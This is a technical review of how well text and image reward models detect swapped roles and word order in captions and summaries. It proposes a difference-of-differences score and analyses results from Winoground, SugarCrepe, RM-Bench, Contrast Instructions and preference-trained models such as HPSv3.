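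*RewardExplainer*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), trains a language model to describe a reward model's preferences. It checks each explanation by adding the described behaviour to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one. For one reward model, explanations from the best explainer passed both checks 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's. The method can reveal which behaviours raise a score, including ones nobody thought to test. It is less suited to testing sensitivity to who did what to whom, because swapping the roles neither adds nor removes a behaviour.

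### Four scores instead of two

Comparing two scores can give the wrong answer about structure even when the edit is perfect. Take two captions with the same words, c₀ and c₁, and the image that fits each, i₀ and i₁. Suppose an image reward model gives these scores:

| | Image i₀ | Image i₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Caption c₀ | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Caption c₁ | 0.5 | 0.1 |

This model passes Winoground's text test because each image scores higher with its own caption (0.6 against 0.5, and 0.1 against 0.0). It fails the image test because c₁ scores higher with the wrong image (0.5 against 0.1). The model does respond to whether the caption and image match, but that effect is smaller than the half-point by which i₀ outscores i₁ on average.

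The *difference of differences* separates the two effects:

D = [s(c₀, i₀) − s(c₁, i₀)] − [s(c₀, i₁) − s(c₁, i₁)] = 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2.

The response-only term, here the image's appeal, cancels within each bracket because both scores are for the same image. The two captions' prompt-only terms contribute the same amount to each bracket, so they cancel in the subtraction.

If a scorer treats the caption as a bag of words, D is exactly zero, however well the scorer analyses the images. Since c₀ and c₁ contain the same words, they get the same score with any given image, and both brackets are zero. This requires the captions to differ only in word order. If one caption has an extra word, a bag-of-words scorer might respond to that word more strongly with one image than with the other, and D could differ from zero.

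D measures whether the scorer matches the arrangement in the caption with the arrangement in the image, so a D of zero does not prove that the scorer ignores word order. A model that penalises odd captions such as "the grass is eating the horse" responds to word order, but it does so whatever the image shows, so the effect cancels out in D.

A reward model with a positive D can still be too inaccurate to use. With c₁ as the prompt, best-of-n selection between these two images would still pick the wrong one, because the match outweighs the half-point advantage of i₀ only if D is greater than 1. A test should therefore report both how often D is positive, which is 50% of the time for random scores, and how often the reward model ranks the responses correctly for each prompt. The size of D means little by itself, but dividing it by the typical score gap between two responses to the same prompt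 would make it comparable across models.

### Controls for a role-reversal test

For text, the four scores come from scoring each of the two accusations as a summary of a nurse's complaint and as a summary of the mirrored complaint, made by a doctor. A reward model that always gave the higher score to the sentence with the nurse as accuser would get a perfect result on the nurse's complaint alone, but across both complaints it would be right half of the time and its D would be zero.

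Both directions should also be equally plausible. "The patient operated on the surgeon" may score badly because it is strange, not because it contradicts the prompt. The difference of differences removes this penalty if it is constant, but ordinary ranking accuracy does not. And if the mirrored prompt has a patient operating on a surgeon, a reward model might reasonably score responses as if the prompt contained a mistake. Using reversible verbs such as "accused", "thanked" or "followed" with two people of similar standing avoids both problems.

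The two responses should have the same length and be equally fluent. Exchanging two singular nouns usually achieves this, but other swaps change the forms of words. For example, "The nurse blames the doctors" becomes "The doctors blame the nurse", and "she blamed him" becomes "he blamed her". One can check fluency by comparing the probabilities that a language model gives to the two sentences without any prompt.

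The wording of the prompt can also affect the result. If the complaint contains the sentence "The nurse accused the doctor", a scorer that counts shared word pairs will find "nurse accused" in both the complaint and the true summary, and will pass even if it doesn't represent who accused whom. Putting the complaint in the passive removes that cue but adds another, because the doctor now comes first in the complaint, as in the false summary. If half of the complaints are in the active and half in the passive, neither shared word pairs nor order of mention can give the right answer every time.

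Finally, the test needs a comparison edit that keeps the meaning, such as putting the true summary in the passive. Suppose reversing the roles lowers the score by 0.3. If the passive lowers it by only 0.02, the reward model is responding to the roles. If the passive lowers it by 0.5, the model has scored the false, role-reversed summary above the true passive one, even though it passed the role-reversal test.

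## Text reward models on reversed roles and changed prompts

In the most direct test of whether text reward models notice reversed roles, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) took summaries of Reddit posts and reversed the roles of the people in them. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original summary 92.9% of the time, and their 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it 97.2% of the time (an appendix gives 93.1% and 97.4%). A bag-of-words scorer would get 50% if the reversals only rearranged the words.

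Three years later, reward models built on LLaMA-7B were given two similar prompts and a good response to each, and scored close to chance at matching the responses to the prompts. This test looks similar to the earlier one but measures something different, and neither covers the reward models in use today.

### Reversed roles in Reddit summaries

The reward models did much better on role reversals than on ordinary comparisons. On pairs of summaries from a single language model, the larger reward model agreed with labellers 70.8% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another only 68.6% of the time on those pairs, so many of the pairs were close in quality, whereas a summary that reverses the roles is usually wrong.

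The backbone probably helped, because it had already learned to write summaries, a task that often requires knowing who did what in the post. The labelling probably helped too, because labellers judged summaries by how faithfully they conveyed the post, and a summary that blamed the wrong person would tend to lose.

In several other tests in the same appendix, one of two summaries is meant to be better. The table shows how often each reward model preferred it.

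| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Three random sentences, in order | Same sentences, shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Title of the post | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Title of the post | Same title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
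| Summary by the post's author | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

Shuffling sentences changes their order but not the words within them, so a bag-of-words scorer would again give both versions the same score. The larger reward model scored the original order higher about three-quarters of the time. This figure is lower than the one for reversed roles, which is reasonable because shuffled sentences are harder to follow but usually still true.

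The title test checks whether the reward model compares the summary with the post at all. Both models nearly always preferred the right title, even when the wrong one came from the same forum. A model could do this by matching topics alone, so the test shows that the models used the prompt but not that they used structure.

The models did much worse in the last two rows. The larger model scored a single title above the same title written twice in only 58.4% of cases, which a bias toward length would explain. The smaller model usually gave a higher score to a summary with a pointless "What should I do?" at the end, although the posts in this test came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice. A reward model can therefore be very sensitive to reversed roles and still have crude biases that depend only on the response.

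### Small edits by people

The labellers' small improvements to summaries are a more natural test, since people chose what to change. The larger reward model undervalued edits that shortened a summary, but when an edit lengthened the summary, the model scored the edited version higher about as often as people preferred it (89.2% against 88.6% in the appendix).

The averages over all the edits were also close, at 83.7% and 85.6%, but the model and the person often disagreed about individual edits. They gave the same verdict in 76.7% of cases, excluding those in which the person was unsure. Because both usually favour the edit, they would agree about 74% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. The reward model therefore seems to have rejected mostly different edits from the ones people rejected. Two people might not agree much more often, since many of the edits were minor.

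Some one-word edits changed the score considerably. In one summary, a labeller changed "I don't like her" to "I still like her", and the reward rose by 0.64. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this rise corresponds to a 65% probability that the edited summary is better. In another summary, someone smashes the writer's phone, and a labeller changed what the writer lost from "a good friend" to "a good phone". The reward fell by 0.64, although the edit was meant as an improvement. Stiennon and colleagues drew these examples from edits that changed the reward by more than 0.5, so the examples do not show how often a small edit has such a large effect.

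### How hard were the reversals?

Stiennon and colleagues say they built their test sets by hand, and their results include no check on whether the reversed summaries were as fluent and plausible as the originals. The reward models might therefore have rejected some reversals, such as "I evicted my landlord", only because they were odd.

Reddit posts are also mostly about the writer, which makes it hard to reverse roles by only reordering the words. Reversing "My boyfriend forgot my birthday" gives "I forgot my boyfriend's birthday", which replaces one "my" with "I". A bag-of-words scorer can therefore score the two sentences differently, although it has no principled way to tell which one fits the post.

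It is possible to estimate how much oddness would be needed to explain the results. Suppose a reward model always rejects the reversals that read oddly and guesses on the rest. If a share p of the reversals read oddly, its expected accuracy is

p + (1 − p)/2.

p would have to be 94% to reach 97.2%, and 86% to reach the smaller model's 92.9%. Such high shares are unlikely if the researchers took ordinary care, so the reward models probably did compare the roles in the summary with those in the post. But clumsy reversals could have made many cases easy. Scoring the same pairs without their posts would show how many were easy.

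The test also measures only the share of correct rankings, so it doesn't show whether the penalty for reversed roles would outweigh the preference for longer summaries.

### Matching responses to similar prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested whether reward models respond to changes in the prompt. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, draws on four datasets covering question answering, translation, paraphrasing and summarisation. Each example has two prompts, x₁ and x₂, and the responses people preferred for them, y₁ and y₂. The researchers used a sentence-embedding model to find prompts that were similar but not equivalent, with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9.

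One pair of prompts asks for the three primary colours in subtractive and in additive colour models. The answers are cyan, magenta and yellow for the one, and red, green and blue for the other. The benchmark has two measures:

- *Response consistency* is the share of examples in which r(x₁, y₁) > r(x₁, y₂), so that the right response beats the wrong one for the same prompt.
- *Instruction consistency* is the share in which r(x₁, y₁) > r(x₂, y₁), so that a response scores higher with its own prompt than with the other one.

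Chance is 50% on both. The researchers used a separate reward model for each dataset, all built on LLaMA-7B. They also trained versions on extra examples taken from the training data and in the benchmark's format. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Measure | Scorer | Questions | Translation | Paraphrase | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference pairs | Standard reward model | 67.3 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
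| | With contrast training | 67.9 | 79.3 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 76.6 |
| Response consistency | Standard reward model | 50.1 | 56.4 | 60.1 | 47.7 | 53.6 |
| | With contrast training | 60.9 | 67.0 | 68.2 | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| | People | 81.0 | 89.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| Instruction consistency | Standard reward model | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| | With contrast training | 58.4 | 64.5 | 67.7 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
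| | People | 82.1 | 84.3 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 81.7 |

The human figures are rough because they come from majority votes by three of the researchers on 100 examples, but the gap of about 30 points is too large to be sampling error.

The standard reward models were right on about three-quarters of ordinary preference pairs but could barely match responses to prompts. This is what one would expect from a reward model that relies mainly on the response-only term. That term can separate good responses from bad ones, but it cannot identify which of two good responses answers the question.

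The 53.6% for response consistency is stronger evidence than the instruction consistency score, because response consistency compares responses to the same prompt, as the training loss does. Instruction consistency compares scores across prompts, which the training loss never does, and Shen and colleagues expected lower scores on it because reward models learn to rank responses, not instructions.

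Even this low figure doesn't prove that the reward models ignored the prompt, because a preference for one of the two responses could have outweighed any credit they gave for matching the prompt. The benchmark contains the four texts needed to compute the difference of differences, but each of its two measures compares only two scores.

Contrast training raised response consistency by 10.6 points and instruction consistency by 13.5. Shen and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the training examples had the same format as the test. The gain still shows that the architecture can make more use of the prompt than it does after standard training. Two lighter fixes, which did not use the benchmark's format, brought the averages only to 57.3% and 54.1%.

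Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose by just one point with contrast training, so that figure alone would hardly have revealed the improvement.

### Why the two results are compatible

Reversing the roles in a summary reorders its words but leaves the content words almost the same. The two responses in Contrast Instructions usually have different content words. The summarisation example pairs an article about a woman left homeless by storms in New York with one about a couple in Devon who had almost given up hope of having a child, so the summaries describe different people and events. The articles may count as similar partly because both prompts begin with the same instruction to summarise.

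A scorer that counted the words shared by the article and the summary, ignoring word order, would probably get most such examples right and beat the reward model that scored 47.7% on summaries. Low scores on Contrast Instructions therefore suggest that these models made little use of the prompt in any form. They are poor evidence for the narrower claim that reward models match content but ignore structure.

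Doing well on Contrast Instructions does not imply doing well on role reversals, or vice versa. The word-counting scorer would do badly on role reversals, where both summaries share about the same words with the post. A scorer that only judged whether a response made sense by itself might do well on role reversals, if enough of the reversed summaries read oddly, but would get 50% on Contrast Instructions.

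The reward models also differed. On the title test, Stiennon and colleagues' models matched responses to posts with 97% accuracy. That test is easier than Contrast Instructions, because two random posts from one forum are probably less alike than two prompts chosen for their similarity. But accuracy on Contrast Instructions was only about 50%, and training may account for some of this large difference. Stiennon and colleagues started from a backbone that already wrote summaries, whereas Shen and colleagues trained most of their models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

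### When one word of the prompt changes

Newer reward models do respond to small changes in the prompt, at least when the change is a striking word. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, most near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

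They then replaced "greatest" with "best" and with "worst". The scores for "best" closely followed those for "greatest". Words with positive associations scored higher with both of those prompts, while words with negative associations scored higher with "worst".

This is good evidence that the reward models combine the prompt with the response, since no term that depends on only one of them could make one kind of word win under "best" and another under "worst".

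The reversal was incomplete. Many tokens scored badly under both prompts, as expected for fragments of computer code, but a few scored well under both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently invented word for realising that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Christian and colleagues also found that common words tended to score higher. After they controlled for words' positive and negative associations, this held for eight of the ten models under "worst" but only two under "best". These patterns look like preferences about the response alone that remain when the question changes.

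None of this requires the reward model to process sentence structure. A bag-of-features scorer could favour negative answers whenever the prompt contains "worst", because the definition allows features of the prompt and response to interact. The experiment replaced one word with another, but a test of structure would need two prompts with the same words in different orders.

### Benchmarks with factual errors

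Most later tests with meaning-changing edits have the same limitation. They replace or add content, so they measure whether a reward model detects false statements, not whether it tracks who did what to whom.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of responses written mostly by the same language model, GPT-4o. Earlier benchmarks often took the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the stronger model's style. For the chat part of RM-Bench, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked both versions.

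In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but the score fell only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. The clause changed the score about twenty times as much as the error did.

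This is a failure to detect a changed word, which a bag-of-words scorer could avoid by learning that "cat" and "box" go with "superposition" and not with "entanglement". Ranking correctly here also requires some physics knowledge, whereas a reader can tell from the post alone that a summary with reversed roles is wrong.

To separate content from style, Liu and colleagues produced every response in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting, then compared each correct version with each wrong one. Averaged over all parts of the benchmark and all style combinations, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right 70.1% of the time and the much larger Nemotron-340B-Reward was right 69.5% of the time. When the wrong response had the more attractive style, accuracy for the best models fell to 46.6%, slightly below chance.

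These averages don't measure sensitivity to small edits, because only the 129 chat examples contain inserted errors. The others compare right and wrong solutions to math and programming problems, or refusals and answers to risky requests. Even the chat examples are not perfectly matched in length. The short right and wrong answers both average 40 tokens, but the detailed wrong answers average 406 and the detailed right ones 351. A preference for longer answers would therefore lower accuracy even when both answers have the same style.

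In a smaller example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a more recent reward model, built on Qwen3-32B, responds correctly to false additions. The prompt asks for the capital of Italy, and "Rome" gets the highest score. Extending the answer to "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia, lowers the score, as does adding that Rome is known as "The City of Love". Adding the correct nickname, "The Eternal City", also lowers the score at first, but the score partly recovers by the end. The model evidently distinguishes a true nickname from a false one in this example, but the two additions contain different words, so the comparison doesn't test sensitivity to reversed roles.

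### Do sensitive scores mean lexical matching?

Some researchers attribute unstable scores to reward models matching words instead of understanding sentences. This resembles the claim that reward models are bag-of-features scorers, but the evidence for it comes from edits meant to preserve meaning.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, applied ten such edits to preference pairs and tested 26 reward models. For each pair, they computed the probability the model gave the better response before and after the edit. They divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size, and used a permutation test to check whether the drop could be due to chance.

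On the chat part of RM-Bench, replacing important words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 models, and translating the responses into another language did so for 22. Zang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models may rely on superficial word matching.

There is another explanation, at least for the synonyms. The two responses in these pairs may differ by a single factual error, which may lie in one of the important words. If the edit replaces "entanglement" with a vaguer term, the wrong answer becomes less clearly wrong, and the reward model should be less confident. The paper describes the edited responses as equivalent in meaning in one place, and these two edits as altering the core of the meaning in another.

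None of the edits reverses roles, so even if every edit preserved the meaning, the result would not show whether the models also respond to the arrangement of words.

### Are there role-reversal tests of current models?

No one appears to have published a role-reversal test of a text reward model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent results concern other kinds of order or other kinds of input. Xu and colleagues found that disrupting the flow of reasoning in a mathematical solution, or cutting the solution short, substantially changed reward models' scores. Both findings suggest that these models respond to how the steps fit together, much as the earlier summary models responded to shuffled sentences. They don't show whether the models' scores would change if two people exchanged roles within a sentence.

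For negation, the closest measurement comes from models that answer questions about images. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B changed its answer 77.5% of the time when a question was negated. A consistent judge would change its answer every time.

The general claim that reward models are insensitive to things that should matter therefore has little recent support on structure. Verhoeven and colleagues cite two papers for it: the 2023 study that introduced Contrast Instructions, and *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), which is about training signals for reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

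Current reward models could be better or worse than those of 2020 at tracking who did what to whom. Their backbones are far stronger, which should make roles easier to extract. But their preference data probably contain fewer examples that teach the distinction. Some summaries written by weaker language models presumably confused the people involved, and labellers could penalise the mistake. Stronger language models seldom make this mistake, so fewer preference pairs now turn on it.

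The vocabulary experiment of Christian and colleagues suggests a simple way to test this. A prompt could state that "The nurse accused the doctor" and ask who was accused, with "nurse" and "doctor" as the possible answers. A second prompt would swap the two nouns. Because both prompts contain the same words, a bag-of-words scorer must favour the same answer for both and get exactly one right. The right and wrong answers also don't differ in length or grammar, since each is a single noun. Half of the prompts should use the passive, so that the order of the nouns does not reveal the answer.

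## Image reward models on swapped captions

The comparison with CLIP is closest for reward models that score images, because some of them started as CLIP. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between generated images, and their reward still depends on the similarity between an image vector and a caption vector. ImageReward started from BLIP, whose text network can attend to the image while it processes the caption. HPSv3 started from a generative vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input.

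Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, compared the datasets on which these models learned:

| Reward model | Backbone | Comparisons in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 584,000 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,000 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million |

In all four datasets, people compared images for the same prompt, so the training loss never compares one image's scores under two captions.

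### Scores below chance

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) tested the three older reward models on Winoground and EqBen in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. Each example in both benchmarks has two images and two captions. In Winoground, the two captions use the same words, and each matches one of the two photographs. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Scorer | Winoground, text | Winoground, image | Winoground, group | EqBen, group |
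|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| CLIP L/14 | 27.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 25.0 |
| PickScore | 23.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 23.6 |
| HPSv2 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 17.1 |
| BLIP-2 | 43.3 | 21.3 | 17.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageReward | 42.8 | 15.3 | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | – |

All three reward models had group scores below chance on Winoground. Preference training evidently did not fix CLIP's weakness, but it's unclear from the table whether it made the weakness worse, because PickScore and HPSv2 started from a larger CLIP than the one listed.

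Low image scores would be expected from a model that has learned what people find attractive, because the more appealing photograph can score higher under both captions even if each photograph scores better with its own caption than with the other. Random scores don't consistently favour one photograph, so they pass a quarter of the time. The reward models did better on EqBen, which would make sense if the two images in its examples look more alike and so differ less in appeal.

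A photograph's appeal can't explain why HPSv2 scored only 11.5% on the text test, because that test compares two captions for the same photograph. HPSv2 must often have given one caption the higher score whichever photograph it was paired with. The part of its score that depended only on the caption was therefore large compared with the part that depended on how well the caption matched the photograph.

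### One image, two captions

Su and colleagues tested the same models two years later, along with HPSv3. They kept the image fixed and checked whether the correct caption scored higher than an incorrect one, so chance is 50%. They converted several existing benchmarks to this format. SugarCrepe has captions with added, replaced or swapped elements, What'sUp tests positions such as "above", and CV-Bench has questions about spatial relations and counting. ImageRewardDB, included for comparison, contains ordinary human preferences between two images.

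| Model | ImageRewardDB | Winoground | SugarCrepe, swaps | CV-Bench, relations | What'sUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 71.9 | 53.5 | 48.9 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 83.9 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 64.9 | 51.7 | 50.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 79.1 | 85.9 |

On Winoground, the older reward models were right 54–57% of the time, slightly above chance. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' below-chance scores. A model that scores the same caption higher for both photographs gets one of the two right, which counts as 50% here but as zero on the text test, where both must be right.

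Together, the two studies show how often this happened. If a model is right on both photographs in a share b of examples and on exactly one in a share s, its accuracy on single photographs is b + s/2. Lin and colleagues' text score gives b, and Su and colleagues' accuracy gives b + s/2. The last two columns below follow from these figures, assuming both studies ran the same versions of the models in the same way.

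| Model | Right on both | Right on single photographs | Same caption favoured for both | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| HPSv2 | 11.5 | 54.2 | 85 | 3 |
| PickScore | 23.8 | 54.6 | 62 | 15 |
| ImageReward | 42.8 | 56.8 | 28 | 29 |

HPSv2 scored the same caption higher for both photographs in about 85% of examples. In the other 15%, it was right on both photographs nearly four times as often as it was wrong on both. Its scores therefore depend on how well the caption matches the image, but this effect is usually too weak to overcome its bias towards one caption. ImageReward has a much higher text score, mainly because the caption it scores higher changes with the photograph more often. When that caption did change, ImageReward was right only about three times in five.

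### Choosing between images for one prompt

A reward model's preference for certain captions does no harm when the model only has to choose between images for the same prompt. If that preference were HPSv2's only problem, the model should be good at picking the image that fits a complicated prompt.

*GenAI-Bench* (2024) tested this with 800 prompts from professional designers. Two image generators, DALL-E 3 and SD-XL, each made nine images per prompt, and three annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 1 to 5. For the harder prompts, which involve counting, comparison or logic, the table shows how much the average rating rose when each scorer picked the best of nine images, compared with a random pick.

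| Scorer | DALL-E 3 | SD-XL |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | +0.01 | +0.13 |
| PickScore | +0.04 | +0.15 |
| ImageReward | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| VQAScore | +0.28 | +0.27 |
| The human ratings themselves | +0.69 | +0.68 |

HPSv2 barely helped with DALL-E 3, although better images were available. The prompt-only term cancels in this test, so it can't explain the weakness. Either the reward models' scores hardly depended on how well the images matched the prompt, or the images' appeal outweighed the match. Lin and colleagues' VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. Without preference training, it achieved about 40% of the possible gain with both generators. Its group score on Winoground was 46%.

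The prompts show that the older reward models judged complicated prompts poorly, even in the situation developers trained them for. But the prompts do not isolate sentence structure, since a reward model can also fail by miscounting.

### Why ImageReward does well on some swaps

The failure varies in severity. ImageReward chose the correct caption for 83.9% of SugarCrepe's swaps, compared with 71.9% for CLIP, but it was near chance on spatial relations. Training CLIP with hard negatives produced large gains on relations such as "wearing" but none on left and right.

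Part of the difference between SugarCrepe and Winoground may come from how they pair captions with images. In Winoground, each caption is correct for one of two images and wrong for the other, so preferring natural-sounding captions cannot raise a model's accuracy. SugarCrepe has only one image for each pair of captions, so this preference can help if the edited captions sound slightly less natural.

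PickScore and HPSv2 also had this advantage but scored only 64.9% and 67.0% on the swaps. ImageReward's backbone may therefore have helped too, because it combines the caption with the image before computing a score. To check for a preference about wording, one could score the SugarCrepe captions with unrelated images. If the correct captions still scored higher on average, the 83.9% would partly reflect that preference.

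HPSv3 is the newest of the four models, with the largest backbone and the most preference data. It was far better than the older models on spatial relations and ten points better on Winoground, but its accuracy on SugarCrepe swaps was the same as CLIP's. It did worse than all the older models when the edit added something false to the caption (79.9%, against 96.1% for ImageReward).

### Did preference training weaken HPSv3?

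Su and colleagues attribute HPSv3's mistakes to its preference training. To support this, they tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model they describe as HPSv3's base. Their score was the model's probability of answering "yes" to the question "Is this a good image of" followed by the caption.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 56.6 | 66.8 |
| Winoground | 83.4 | 66.9 |
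| SugarCrepe, replacements | 95.4 | 78.2 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 95.7 | 72.1 |
| What'sUp | 97.0 | 85.9 |

HPSv3 was about ten points better at predicting human preferences and much worse at everything else in the table. But its base is Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier model, not Qwen2.5-VL. Ma and colleagues state that they started from Qwen2-VL-7B and trained all of its parameters. The training configuration in the *HPSv3* software package lists the same checkpoint, and *HPSv3++* (2026), which describes HPSv3's successor, also gives it as the original backbone.

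The differences in the table therefore combine the effect of preference training with any improvement from Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL, so the loss from preference training alone is probably smaller. For it to be zero, Qwen2-VL would have to be no better than CLIP at SugarCrepe swaps, which is unlikely, but these figures do not determine the size of the loss.

CLIP ViT-H/14 is a better-matched baseline for PickScore and HPSv2 because both are built on it. Su and colleagues do not say which version of CLIP they tested, but its accuracy on ImageRewardDB, 57.1%, equals the figure Ma and colleagues report for ViT-H/14. If it is the same model, preference training left accuracy on Winoground almost unchanged and lowered accuracy on SugarCrepe swaps by five to seven points.

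The choice of training pairs makes some loss plausible. Ma and colleagues included images from 16 generators as well as real photographs, and of the pairs they had annotated, they kept only those on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence. Such pairs probably differ in overall quality far more often than in which object is red. HPSv3 did learn to respond to quality. It gives images from a generator called Kolors an average score of 10.55 and images from the older Stable Diffusion 2.0 an average of −0.24. Kolors may also follow prompts better, but with a gap of almost 11 points, a swapped attribute is unlikely to change which image scores higher.

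### A drop that need not mean forgetting

Even if HPSv3 were compared with the right base model, lower accuracy on this test would not prove that training had made it worse at matching captions with images. The preference pairs compare images for the same prompt, so they do not constrain the part of the score that depends only on the prompt. Training could therefore have raised one caption's score enough for it to beat the other caption on both photographs, without changing which photograph scores higher for either caption.

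The base model has less room for such a shift. It is asked whether the image and caption match, and its score is a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1.

Su and colleagues' results for another reward model, UnifiedReward, fit this explanation. It was trained on ratings of single images as well as on comparisons, and ratings constrain how scores for different prompts compare. It reached 75.9% on Winoground, nine points more than HPSv3, but only 60.0% on ImageRewardDB. UnifiedReward-Think, an extension trained only to compare two images, scored 66.1% on Winoground. However, these models differ in other ways, and Su and colleagues had to prompt UnifiedReward-Think for single-image ratings, which it was never trained to give.

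### Fine-tuning Qwen3-2B

Su and colleagues removed the doubt about the base model by training models themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-2B, a smaller vision-language model, on about 120,000 pairs from ImageRewardDB. They trained an added linear head together with the last nine layers of the language model and left the image encoder unchanged. They later repeated the experiment with SmolVLM2, a model of similar size with a different design.

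| Test | Qwen3-2B, before → after | SmolVLM2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 55.3 → 66.3 | 55.7 → 58.4 |
| Winoground | 75.9 → 66.8 | 69.7 → 62.8 |
| SugarCrepe, replacements | 94.2 → 88.1 | 85.5 → 86.8 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 93.4 → 84.4 | 83.3 → 71.4 |
| What'sUp | 91.2 → 73.2 | 76.4 → 59.8 |
| CountBench (counting) | 82.8 → 82.9 | 69.7 → 70.5 |

Preference training lowered both models' accuracy on swapped captions and spatial relations. Accuracy on Winoground fell by 9 points for Qwen3-2B and by 16.5 points in the mismatched comparison for HPSv3.

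Accuracy also fell more on swaps than on replacements, and it held steady on counting. With SmolVLM2, accuracy on replacements rose slightly while accuracy on swaps fell by 12 points, although the two had started almost level. One would expect this pattern if preference training mainly weakened the use of word arrangement. It is also some evidence against explaining the loss by the prompt-only term alone, because that term should differ at least as much between captions with different words as between captions with the same words.

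Su and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the loss:

- **Smaller updates.** They used LoRA or trained only the last four layers. This preserved slightly more accuracy on the caption tests and cost some accuracy on preferences. Even the most restricted runs lost a lot.
- **Weight merging.** They averaged the fine-tuned backbone with the original one in different proportions. Accuracy on the caption tests was below a straight line between the two models' results, and especially poor when the mixture contained only a little of the fine-tuned backbone.
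- **Calibrated yes-probabilities.** They removed the new head and trained the probability of "yes" directly on the preference pairs. Accuracy on the caption tests stayed near the original level at first and then fell only mildly, but accuracy on preferences was about two points lower than with the head.

They concluded that preference training erodes the backbone's visual abilities. But some of these results suggest that the new head is also to blame. The head computes r = w·h + c from the hidden state h, and its weights w start at random values. For a pair of images with the same prompt, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

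−(1 − σ(d)) (h₁ − h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states for the preferred and rejected images and d is the difference between their scores. Any part of the hidden state that depends only on the prompt is the same in h₁ and h₂, so it cancels. The weights on that part receive no gradient from preference pairs and keep their random starting values unless something else changes them. As a result, two captions for the same image can get different scores for no good reason.

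A random prompt-only term would explain why checkpoints from early in training did worse on the caption tests than later ones, which would be odd if the cause were gradual forgetting. The term does the most damage early on, before the head has learned much about how well the image matches the prompt. Small updates to the backbone would not remove it, and a merged backbone close to the original would not help if the head could not use what the backbone encodes.

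The runs with calibrated yes-probabilities are the most informative because they used the same layers and the same preference pairs without a new head, and the model kept most of the ability. They are an imperfect control, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so under the Bradley–Terry loss this model can never assign a human choice a probability above σ(1) ≈ 73%. That limits how well it can fit the preferences and may also have limited how much the backbone changed.

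The Qwen3-2B runs therefore show that reward models trained in the standard way score swapped captions less accurately than the models they started from. They do not show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the backbone and how much from the head, which is not trained to put different captions on the same scale.

### Tests with the prompt held fixed

Su and colleagues tested their preference-trained Qwen3-2B on the alignment part of MJ-Bench, in which people have labelled which of two generated images better satisfies a shared prompt. The model was right 62.4% of the time, so it is weak at this task. They give no figure for the model before preference training, which we would need to tell whether the training made it worse.

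*HPSv3++* reports that HPSv3 scored 69.0% on the same test and 97.6% on the image-quality part of MJ-Bench. The quality pairs may be easier, but no prompt-only term affects either score, so HPSv3 has real difficulty judging which image fits the prompt, in addition to any problem with comparing captions.

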